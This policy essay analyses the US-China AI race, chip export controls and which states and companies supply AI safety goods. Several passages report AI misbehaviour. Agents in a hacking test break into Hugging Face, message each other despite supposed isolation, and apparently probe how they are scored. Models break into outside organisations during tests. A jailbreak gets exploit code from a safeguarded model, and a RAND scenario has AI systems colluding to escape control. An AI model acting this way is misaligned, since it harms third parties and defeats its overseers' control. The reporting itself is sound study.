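Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials would make this choice badly, accepting a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seemed intolerable. By contrast, Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

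American policy could also change the 20% in this example, lowering it by slowing Chinese research or raising it by convincing Chinese leaders that they have to compete.

### Chip export controls

American limits on chip exports are the best available test of which effect is larger. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, officials acted partly because they believed the first country to build human-level AI might gain a permanent advantage.

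*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, because developers struggled to get the best chips and enough computing power. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) identifies the ban on extreme ultraviolet machines as the most powerful measure. Without these machines, China can design good chips but has trouble making the most advanced ones.

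Chinese companies responded by smuggling chips, buying weaker ones that the rules allowed, and developing models and software that needed less computing power. Huawei also built a domestic alternative, the Ascend 910C. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described the chip as comparable to leading American products and noted that it powered a large system called CloudMatrix 384. But Huawei's total chip output provides only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia's does.

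Phenomenal World (2025) judges that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. They may have done both, by reducing what Chinese companies could do at the time and giving them more reason to become independent. But some of the innovation would have happened anyway. The Chinese government wanted a stronger chip industry long before 2022, and a company with plenty of chips still saves money by using fewer of them.

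American policy then changed direction more than once. The Trump administration loosened the controls, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as evidence that the United States hasn't consistently tried to win a race. By 2025, according to Phenomenal World, the administration's priority was to sell American AI technology worldwide. Yet by late November 2026 the United States had introduced new limits on renting chips to Chinese firms elsewhere in Asia.

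The restrictions now go beyond hardware. In mid-October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's AI from their systems. A scholar at Fudan University responded in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times that constraints make China strengthen its independent technology and its defences, which Washington may then treat as a new threat. He has an obvious interest in blaming the United States, but *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, describes a similar "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China might look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait.

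U.S. export controls on chips have probably made the American lead wider than it would have been, but it isn't clear that they have made the race safer. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, doubling the lead doesn't improve safety if it also doubles the rival's hostility. Researchers can estimate China's chip shortage much more easily than the hostility the controls have caused.

### Who promoted the idea of a race?

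American companies had reasons to promote the idea of a race whether or not China was racing. The Transformer article, which draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim into how the technology industry used this idea, dates American fears of losing to 2017, when China published its national AI plan. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. He was still calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" in August 2026, according to Rendall and colleagues.

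Other companies made similar arguments when the American government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Politicians also helped spread the idea. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests, in testimony and senators' remarks at hearings in 2023 and 2024.

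The idea of an AI race can be very profitable. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls it a critical asset that brings American AI companies government support. Transformer reports that Palantir and Scale AI pushed for more Pentagon spending on AI to counter China, and that both won large defence contracts, worth up to $10 billion for Palantir. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund reportedly grew to more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

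In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." Two months later he co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned that a bid for an AI monopoly would provoke sabotage. The two positions fit together awkwardly. They aren't strictly contradictory, since the paper also calls for the United States to stay competitive, but a Chinese official could easily miss the distinction.

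A warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it. Interests within the industry also differ, and chip controls, for example, reduce Nvidia's sales. Transformer discloses a possible conflict of interest of its own, since its main funder also funded two of the research organisations that, by Transformer's account, influenced the Biden administration's thinking.

### What would show that the race feeds itself?

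The race would reinforce itself only if American talk of a race, or American controls, led China to start a serious effort to build superintelligence, and Americans then cited that effort as a reason to go faster. The best evidence would be Chinese government documents that justified such a programme by pointing to American statements or controls. It would also help to know whether, after American policy tightened, Chinese spending on advanced AI rose by more than existing plans would explain.

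The evidence so far is incomplete. China's 2017 plan came before the American alarm, so Americans didn't simply invent the competition. The later links are clearer, since American officials used the idea of a race to justify the controls, and Chinese commentators now use the controls to justify self-reliance. But Rendall and colleagues don't yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

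The H200 sales could provide another test. If Chinese companies buy the chips and the government puts less effort into replacing them, American pressure was probably driving much of that effort. If the government pushes ahead regardless, it may always have wanted independence, or it may have concluded that the United States could cut off supplies again. In the second case, loosening the controls would do little to slow a race that the controls had helped to start.

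## What have the leading states and companies supplied so far?

Chip controls help the United States stay ahead, but under hegemonic stability theory a leader is also expected to provide something for everyone else. A dominant state or company in AI could fail to do so because it is unwilling, as the United States was in the early 1930s, or because it lacks the power. Telling unwillingness from inability requires looking at what the leading states and companies have supplied, who can use it and who pays for it.

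### American tests, public and secret

The US government has supplied at least one clear public good. In 2023 its National Institute of Standards and Technology published the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and reducing the risks of an AI system. American taxpayers paid for it, and anyone can download it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, lists the framework among national governments' contributions. It also lists the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States launched in 2024 so that governments could test frontier models together. The network is closer to a club good, because only its members take part in the tests.

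CAISI, the US government's testing centre, publishes some of its results, such as its estimate of how far DeepSeek was behind. For models that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, the government chose a more secretive approach in 2026. President Trump signed an executive order on these models on 2 June. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary procedure:

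1. Agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency uses the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model before the public does.

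Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) notes that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. Trump had called off a signing on 21 May, and *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". A 90-day wait by every developer would have used up a third to a half of a lead of six to nine months. The government treated its lead as something to protect and was willing to use one month of it for caution instead of three.

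Keeping sensitive tests secret makes sense, but it's harder to see why the procedure had to be secret too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, asked the administration to publish the framework that agencies had developed under the order. Publishing it would have cost almost nothing. Until the government publishes it, other countries can't copy it and outsiders can't judge whether it works.

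The order directs agencies to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would find software flaws, decide which to fix first and distribute the fixes. Only members take part, but the fixes could also protect people outside the club who use the same software.

### The June export ban

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to require such a licence.

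On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. On 12 June the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

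The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later tested eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that all of them could write the same code.

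Anthropic wanted its models back on sale, but it named the eight models, so others could check the claim. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026) reports that dozens of cybersecurity leaders also questioned the government's case. If they were right, the ban took a useful tool away from defenders and did little to stop attackers, who could have used another model.

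Two weeks after the ban, the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the licence requirement altogether on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to the risks "now presented" by the models, which suggests he thought Anthropic had reduced those risks.

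According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests), which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. This comes close to what a coercive hegemon does in theory. The government made Anthropic pay for a safety good, and Anthropic's users were also worse off because the new classifier refused more harmless requests.

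The legal basis for this pressure was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and companies had relied on them since. The letter also cited rules about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, to justify a licence that covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

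The department has not turned the June letter into a general rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a rule effective 19 November removed a Biden-era control on model weights, which the Trump administration had already said it wouldn't enforce. Under the new rule, a data centre anywhere in the world may need a licence for advanced American chips if it rents out more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. But the June letter showed that the government was prepared to cut off a single company's foreign users overnight without a general rule.

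### Who got the strongest cyber models?

Anthropic was already restricting access to its strongest cyber model before the government stepped in. In April 2026, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, it gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected government and technology partners so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Fortune (2026) describes the members of this programme, Project Glasswing, as a small group that included big technology companies and banks, and reports that Anthropic added another 150 organisations in early June.

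FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic's Fable 5 Shut Down by US Government* reports a total of around 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, which together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. FoxxeLabs is a secondary source, so these figures are only a rough guide, but if they are about right, most countries had no member. Smaller organisations were also less likely to be members than large ones. The June executive order directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, which suggests officials saw this gap.

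Giving everyone access to the model would have let more defenders use it, but also more attackers. Attackers have an advantage at first because fixing a flaw takes longer than exploiting it. Somebody has to write the fix, test it and get every user to install it, while an attacker needs only one system that still has the flaw.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a head start can matter. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious software flaws. Members of the club maintain the software that contains 800 of them, and can fix 100 a week. The other 200 are in software that only outsiders use, and the outsiders can fix 20 a week once they have the model. The table gives the number of flaws that attackers with the model could exploit each week, and the sum of those weekly numbers.

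| Who has the model in the first eight weeks | Members' exposure | Outsiders' exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including attackers | 3,600 | 1,100 |
| Members only | 0 | 1,100 |
| Members and outsiders, but not attackers | 0 | 60 |

Compared with an open release, the club protects its members completely but leaves the outsiders no better or worse off, because they still get the model on the same day as attackers. (In practice, outsiders would gain a little from restricted access because they also use software that members fix. They might also lose a little if attackers who can no longer break into members' systems turn to theirs.) Giving the outsiders early access too would remove almost all of their exposure.

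A larger club is harder to protect from attackers. If each member has a 0.1% chance per month of misusing its access or letting somebody steal it, a club of 50 has about a 5% chance of at least one such failure each month, and a club of 200 has about an 18% chance. This gave Anthropic a real reason to keep the club small, but it doesn't explain which organisations got in. A national computer security team in Brazil or Indonesia isn't obviously riskier than the two-hundredth company on the list, and it could protect many more people who would otherwise have no help.

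A head start is also temporary. Open-weight models lag the leading models by about four months on average. If the same lag holds for cyber skills, defenders have about that long to fix the flaws they find before anyone can download a model that finds the same ones.

Anthropic set up the club, but the American government later helped decide who belonged to it, and US organisations regained access first. When the Commerce Department let trusted partners back in on 26 June, Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of those organisations could use Mythos 5 again, but Glasswing's foreign members had to wait. When the licence requirement ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about restoring their access.

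Other companies followed the same pattern. Mayer Brown reports that another developer showed its new models to the government in June and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group whose names it had given to officials. The developer called this a short-term step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers in September. Its public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but a small group of testers can use its full abilities. OpenAI plans to widen access for defenders in stages through a programme called Daybreak.

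Restricted access has been useful because it probably led to many repairs in software that people everywhere use. It's also the AI good that most resembles access to the hegemon's market in Krasner's theory of trade, because the supplier can offer it as a reward and take it away. Anthropic and OpenAI bear some of the cost, mainly lost revenue from not selling the models to everyone.

### Research and incident reports

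Companies give away much of their safety research, and anyone can use it without becoming a member of anything. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to look for bad behaviour in other models. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published what they found, although they were close rivals and neither was dominant.

Anthropic's account of the Fable dispute also contains some research of this kind. The company explains that its classifiers leave a "safety margin" by deliberately refusing some requests that are probably harmless. It also proposes an industry-wide rating for jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards). The rating would depend on how much a technique adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily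 others can find it. Anthropic is drafting the standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

A common rating would help developers decide what to fix first, and governments could use it to decide when to act. It would also help Anthropic, because the Amazon technique would have scored low: on Anthropic's account, weaker models could do the same thing. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the standard wrong, but it is a reason for people outside the companies to help write it.

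Incident reports are public goods too, though companies have more reason to withhold them. The most detailed so far cover a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026 during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI and the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scoring them.

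Any developer that runs many agents at once can learn from what OpenAI published about the attack on Hugging Face. Publishing it took staff time and caused OpenAI embarrassment and political trouble. But it's unclear how much OpenAI would have published if it had been free to choose, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. Each of these cases had an outside victim that might have spoken up, whereas only the company knows when an agent misbehaves entirely inside its own systems.

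### The White House accord

The US government could make audits and incident reports compulsory for AI companies in the country, but it chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", even for ordinary AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the companies had been disclosing incidents before they signed.

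The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord, in which each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to make sure they don't hack into systems "in unintended ways". Under the accord, an internal team and an independent auditor each check that the monitoring works and report to an independent committee of the company's board. The companies also promise to meet and agree on standards, and accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

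If the companies keep these promises, everyone benefits from safer models, and the companies bear the cost. But the accord gives outsiders almost no way to check whether the companies keep them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing. A company can pick an auditor, agree with it on what to test, and send the results to its own board. Unlike the postwar trade agreement GATT, the accord doesn't define cheating, and a company that breaks its promises faces no penalty.

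So far, the accord mostly gives the companies information they already had, but it may still do some good. A board member who has read an auditor's warning will find it harder to claim ignorance after an accident. The companies' meetings could also produce standards that later become law.

### Selling American AI and voting against the UN panel

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, promotes the sale of complete packages of American AI technology to other countries. The order says that spreading American AI will strengthen relations with allies, secure American technological dominance and make other countries less dependent on adversaries' technology.

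These packages are neither public goods nor club goods in the usual sense, because foreign buyers pay for them and chips that go to one buyer can't go to another. They might improve safety if American models have better safeguards than the alternatives, but that isn't the programme's stated purpose. The programme has more in common with Britain's efforts to open foreign markets in the nineteenth century, which brought Britain both customers and influence.

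The June export ban made American AI harder to sell. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that other countries will hesitate to give up Chinese models now that they have seen the United States switch off American ones without warning. The November chip rule adds to the problem by giving buyers another reason to worry about being cut off. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the United States as committed to the worldwide adoption of its technology, but the rule requires new licences for many sales of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates.

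At the United Nations, the United States opposed a public good that would have cost it very little. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the opportunities and risks of AI, and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the European Union welcomed the consensus behind the decision. The panel will publish a yearly summary of existing research that any government can read.

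In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Assembly's appointment of the panel's members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 countries voted in favour, only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Newsday reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

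Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, who it said had close links to Russian institutions. Britain voted yes and asked the members to publish their working procedures, since other countries would use the reports only if they trusted them. The United States could have asked for a similar safeguard, but it objected to the UN doing this work at all.

The vote didn't stop the panel, whose members started their three-year terms that month. The panel can summarise published research without a hegemon, and much of that research will come from American companies and universities anyway. The United States withheld little besides its approval, though the lack of it may matter if the panel ever asks companies for unpublished information.

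The American attitude had changed quickly. In March 2024 the United States had sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed by consensus. The country had an enormous lead in computing power both then and in 2026, so a loss of power can't explain why its government stopped wanting to lead through the UN.

### Does China offer public goods or seek influence?

Chinese companies give away the weights of most of their leading models, which American companies have become reluctant to do. MacCarthy reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in one of its customer service tools and Perplexity, DoorDash and the legal services company Harvey also use Chinese models. When Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks in June, people who had downloaded Chinese models could keep using them.

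An open-weight model is a public good, but it's much less clear that it makes AI safer. Independent researchers can examine it closely, which they can't do with a model they can only reach over the internet. But users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. As these models improve at cyberattacks, the harm from free access grows, for the reason explained in the Glasswing example.

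The Chinese government may have reached the same conclusion. MacCarthy writes that it is moving towards requiring the country's most capable models to stay closed and available only to approved users, because it fears that the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks. China would then have its own version of the American club. If MacCarthy is right, Chinese models were open because they were behind, and they may not stay open once they catch up.

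China's government has also offered plans for governing AI. Zeng and colleagues list its Global AI Governance Initiative, two versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework and a Global AI Governance Action Plan. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and it sponsored a General Assembly resolution in July 2024 on helping developing countries build up their AI abilities. In the debate on the scientific panel, China's representative asked the experts to make such help a "core issue".

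Supporters can say that China is offering leadership where the United States won't. Writing in Global Times (2026), a director of a research institute at Fudan University argues that Washington prefers small groups that it dominates and is suspicious of bodies that represent everyone. He wrongly describes the February vote as one on whether to establish the panel, which the Assembly had already established by consensus. He is right that the United States refused to sign the declaration of the 2025 AI summit in Paris, but Britain refused too, so this wasn't simply a dominant power rejecting equal treatment.

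Zeng and colleagues argue more carefully for putting the UN at the centre of AI governance. They say that AI risks cross borders, so no country can contain them through its own rules, and that export controls make other countries less able and less willing to cooperate. Many of their report's contributors work for Chinese companies and state institutions, though one of its two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at Cambridge. A UN-centred system would suit China, which can count on support from many developing countries at the UN, but it could also be a good idea.

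Supplying a public good can also bring the supplier influence. The Marshall Plan gave Europe machinery and the United States a great deal of influence. It's therefore more useful to ask whether a country can benefit from the good without accepting the supplier's leadership. Countries can easily do this with a downloaded Moonshot model, since the company can't take it back. They might not be able to do it with a new international organisation, especially if its host has an unusually large say over its staff and agenda.

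A plan is also easy to write. China would give much better evidence of leadership by letting an international body examine its strongest models or by reporting serious incidents at its companies. The United States has not offered an international body such access either.

### What Britain supplies without being dominant

Britain's only leading AI company is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent. The British government still supplies some of the most useful safety goods. Its AI Security Institute, which began work in 2023, tests frontier models and publishes many of its findings, including an estimate of how far Chinese models lag on cyber tasks. The institute also gives away Inspect, software for testing AI models, which saves other governments and laboratories from building their own. British taxpayers fund all this work, most of which is a public good.

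The institute also does work that outsiders can't see in full. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the institute, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards by trying to break them. Later users of Fable and potential targets of its misuse stood to benefit from that work.

Good testing depends more on skilled people than on the biggest data centres, so a middle-sized country can be among the best at it. Supplying this kind of public good doesn't require a dominant state. But Britain relies on developers, most of them American, to give its testers access to their models. The June ban made no exception for allies, so under its terms the British testers who had helped make Fable safer before its release would have needed an American licence to use it afterwards.

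### Couldn't or wouldn't?

The table sorts the main items by who can use them and who pays.

| What was supplied | Who can use it | Who pays | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| American guide to AI risk | Anyone | American taxpayers | Public |
| Government tests under the June 2026 order | The government, the developer and chosen partners | Taxpayers and developers | Club |
| The June export ban | Nobody directly, though everyone gains if it stops attackers | Anthropic and its users | Public in aim, doubtful in effect |
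| Early access to strong cyber models | Organisations that the company, and now the government, approve | Mostly the company | Club, though the repairs help outsiders |
| Published research and incident reports | Anyone | The companies and some non-profits | Public |
| Audits under the White House accord | The company and its board | The company | Neither, unless companies publish them |
| AI exports programme | Buyers with American approval | Mostly the buyers | Neither |
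| Chinese open-weight models | Anyone with enough computing power | Chinese companies | Public, but not clearly a safety good |
| British testing software and published findings | Anyone | British taxpayers | Public |

The American government's record doesn't look much like Kindleberger's benevolent leadership. The clearest public good it has supplied is a document, and Britain, which is far from dominant, supplies similar goods. American companies have shared their research more freely than the government has shared its tests, but they reserve their most valuable protection for chosen partners.

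Coercive leadership describes the Fable dispute well, since government pressure produced a stronger safeguard at a company's expense. It describes US relations with other countries less well. The United States has mostly decided which countries can have its technology, and this protects its lead but doesn't get anyone else to contribute to safety.

The Kindleberger trap applies to only some goods in AI. The United States could easily publish its testing procedure, support the UN panel and give early access to defenders in many more countries, with some precautions. It has chosen not to do the first two and has done only a little of the third, so it lacks the will to supply these goods. China could supply some of the missing goods, but so far it has offered plans and downloadable models more readily than access to its own laboratories. The trap does less harm where a good costs little to supply,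 since Britain and the UN have gone ahead without American leadership.

Restraint is harder for one leader to supply alone. OpenAI and Anthropic showed some willingness to hold back when they paused part of their training in 2026, but neither could have slowed the frontier for long by itself. The United States could slow its own companies by law, but after several months it would need China to hold back too, and it could not guarantee that however generous it was.

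## Who would gain and who would lose under a dominant actor?

If the United States became dominant in AI and supplied many of the missing safety goods, some people could still be worse off than they are now, depending on who paid for the goods and what the American government asked for in return.

### Small allies pay less than their share

Research on military alliances suggests that a dominant actor's small allies would do well. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked why NATO's larger members spent a bigger share of their income on defence than its smaller ones. They imagined two allied countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, with a common enemy. Forces that deter the enemy protect both countries, whoever pays for them. Big Atlantis has more to protect, so it buys more. Once it has bought as much as it wants, extra forces would cost Little Atlantis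 more than they are worth to it, so Little Atlantis buys few or none.

In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Belgium 3.7%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across 14 NATO members, the correlation between a country's rank by size and its rank by share spent was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, partly because it was fighting to keep Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that allies contribute more when their forces also serve their own national purposes.

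*International Security, Multiple Public Good Provisions, and The Exploitation Hypothesis* (2013) finds that countries' behaviour has diverged markedly from the model since the Cold War, and argues that defence consists of several different goods. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* questions whether America's allies were free riders.

If the tendency holds for AI, most American allies would spend little on testing AI models as long as the United States did it for them. Britain already spends more than the tendency would suggest, but its AI Security Institute also gives it expertise and an early look at new systems, much as Portugal's army served Portugal's own aims as well as NATO's.

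Allies can also contribute in ways that don't appear in their budgets. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that a country might make policy concessions instead of supplying troops. The Cato Institute (2023) argues that American policymakers have historically cared more about controlling allies than about sharing costs fairly. In AI, an ally might contribute by restricting its companies' sales to China, which could cost it more than funding a testing institute would.

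### When the hegemon charges

In the earlier example with five actors, each small actor gains 2 from the safety good. A fee of 1 therefore leaves it better off than without the good, while a fee of 3 leaves it worse off.

No small actor would pay 3 voluntarily. Whether it would pay even 1 depends on whether the hegemon can exclude it.

| Fee | Small actor's net gain if it pays | Penalty needed if refusing means losing the good | Penalty needed if it gets the good anyway |
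|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | More than 1 |
| 3 | −1 | More than 1 | More than 3 |

An ally would pay for early access to a strong cyber model because it wouldn't get the model otherwise. It has no such reason to pay for American restraint, which protects it whether or not it pays.

The hegemon can't credibly threaten to stop supplying a good that it badly wants for itself. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that the United States couldn't have made its allies pay by threatening to end its defence spending, because that would have endangered the United States too. A hegemon's threat to leave its most dangerous AI models unguarded would be just as hard to believe. The hegemon has to threaten to withhold something else if it wants to collect a fee for a public good.

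The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma* presents a more optimistic view of conditional protection, but describes a trade-off between sharing costs and keeping control over allies. An ally that pays for its own safety has less need to do what its protector wants.

NATO used a gentler way to charge members for shared pipelines and supply depots. Members agreed in advance what percentage of each new project they would pay, so a country with a 10% share got $10 of facilities for every $1 it spent. Smaller members tended to pay a larger share of their income for these facilities than larger members did, partly because the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries. A similar formula might work for AI testing centres if the allies that helped to pay for them could use them.

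### Chips, models and network hubs

A state can make effective threats if other countries depend on a network that runs through its territory. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain that business networks often grow around a few hubs because new users join the service that others already use, large providers have lower costs, and the operator of a busy hub learns more than its competitors. Banks around the world, for example, arrange transfers through the messaging service SWIFT.

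Companies build these hubs to make money, but a government with legal authority over one can use it for coercion. It can watch what passes through (Farrell and Newman's "panopticon effect") or cut others off (their "chokepoint effect"). When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign companies, including some with no American presence. The French finance minister complained that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet", but the companies couldn't easily ignore the penalties because so much of the world's finance runs through the United States.

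Advanced chips are an imperfect chokepoint because a buyer normally keeps the ones it has, even if the United States and its suppliers refuse to sell it more. A model that runs on its developer's computers gives the hegemon more control, because the developer can cut off a foreign customer's access immediately. The developer can also see the customer's requests, unless it has designed the service to prevent this. A government that obtained records of these requests could learn what foreign officials and scientists were working on.

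The government also needs the legal power to use a hub. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States could collect information from internet companies but had no suitable law for ordering them to cut off other countries. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic, which suggests that export law might provide this power for AI models, though the requirement's legal basis was doubtful.

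Using these powers too often encourages others to find alternatives. In 2018 the United States cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers, and the Chinese government began to seriously reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman think the greater danger to American power is that allies will leave, because they control important parts of the networks or could build their own. In AI, the Netherlands and Taiwan are in that position. Countries that only want a good model can already download a Chinese one, so the United States can probably demand more in return for chips than for models.

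### Who gains in RAND's eight scenarios

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) compare futures in which one actor leads the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with futures in which several do. They define AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. They used earlier writing and 26 interviews to create eight scenarios, which they judge mainly by what happens to American power.

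| Scenario | Who leads | What happens | Who gains power, on RAND's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several | The United States and its allies adopt AGI quickly and deny rivals the chips for it | The United States and its allies |
| Cold War 2 | Several | China draws level, and the two countries compete for influence | China, relative to the United States |
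| The Wild Frontier | Many | AGI spreads to companies, criminals and political radicals | Non-state actors, at the expense of states |
| The Corked Bottle | Several | An accident leads to a treaty, which both powers evade | Nobody clearly |
| The New '90s | One | The US government controls AGI and decides who gets access | The United States |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One | China uses AGI for surveillance and exports it | China |
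| The AGI Coup | One group of companies | AI systems cooperate with one another and escape human control | The AI systems |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One | China fears falling behind permanently and risks war | Nobody |

The mix of outcomes in the table doesn't show which ones are likely, because Pavel and colleagues chose four possible results for American power and wrote one scenario for each under centralised development and another under decentralised development. They also looked for extreme outcomes instead of the most probable ones.

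The scenarios are more useful for identifying what a good outcome depends on, such as whether people keep control of the technology. Development is highly concentrated in both the New '90s and the AGI Coup, but in the first people keep control and the United States prospers, while in the second they lose control and every government loses power.

A scenario that is good for the United States may be bad for other countries. In the New '90s, every other country has to accept whatever access the US government offers. Even in the Multilateral Coalition, the gains go mainly to the United States and its allies, and the scenario includes little about countries outside the alliance.

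### How each party would fare

The next table compares an American hegemon that pays for safety goods, one that uses its power to extract payment, and continued rivalry with China. The entries are rough judgements based on the theory and the evidence so far.

| Party | Benevolent hegemon | Coercive hegemon | Continued rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Bears most of the cost, gains influence | Gains money and obedience until others leave | Spends heavily to stay ahead |
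| US companies | Sell widely, but give away more safety work | Lose customers when the government cuts off access | Win state contracts, but feel pressure to cut corners |
| US citizens | Are safer, but pay the taxes | May share the gains, but face a more powerful government | Face more risk of accidents and war |
| Allies | Get cheap protection | Pay in money or obedience | Can bargain for better terms, with less safety |
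| China | Is safer from accidents, but dependent | Loses most | Keeps its independence, at some risk |
| Middle powers | Get access, but little say | Have to take sides | Can play suppliers off against each other |
| Poor countries | Get help they couldn't afford | Have little to bargain with | Get offers, if they are strategically useful |
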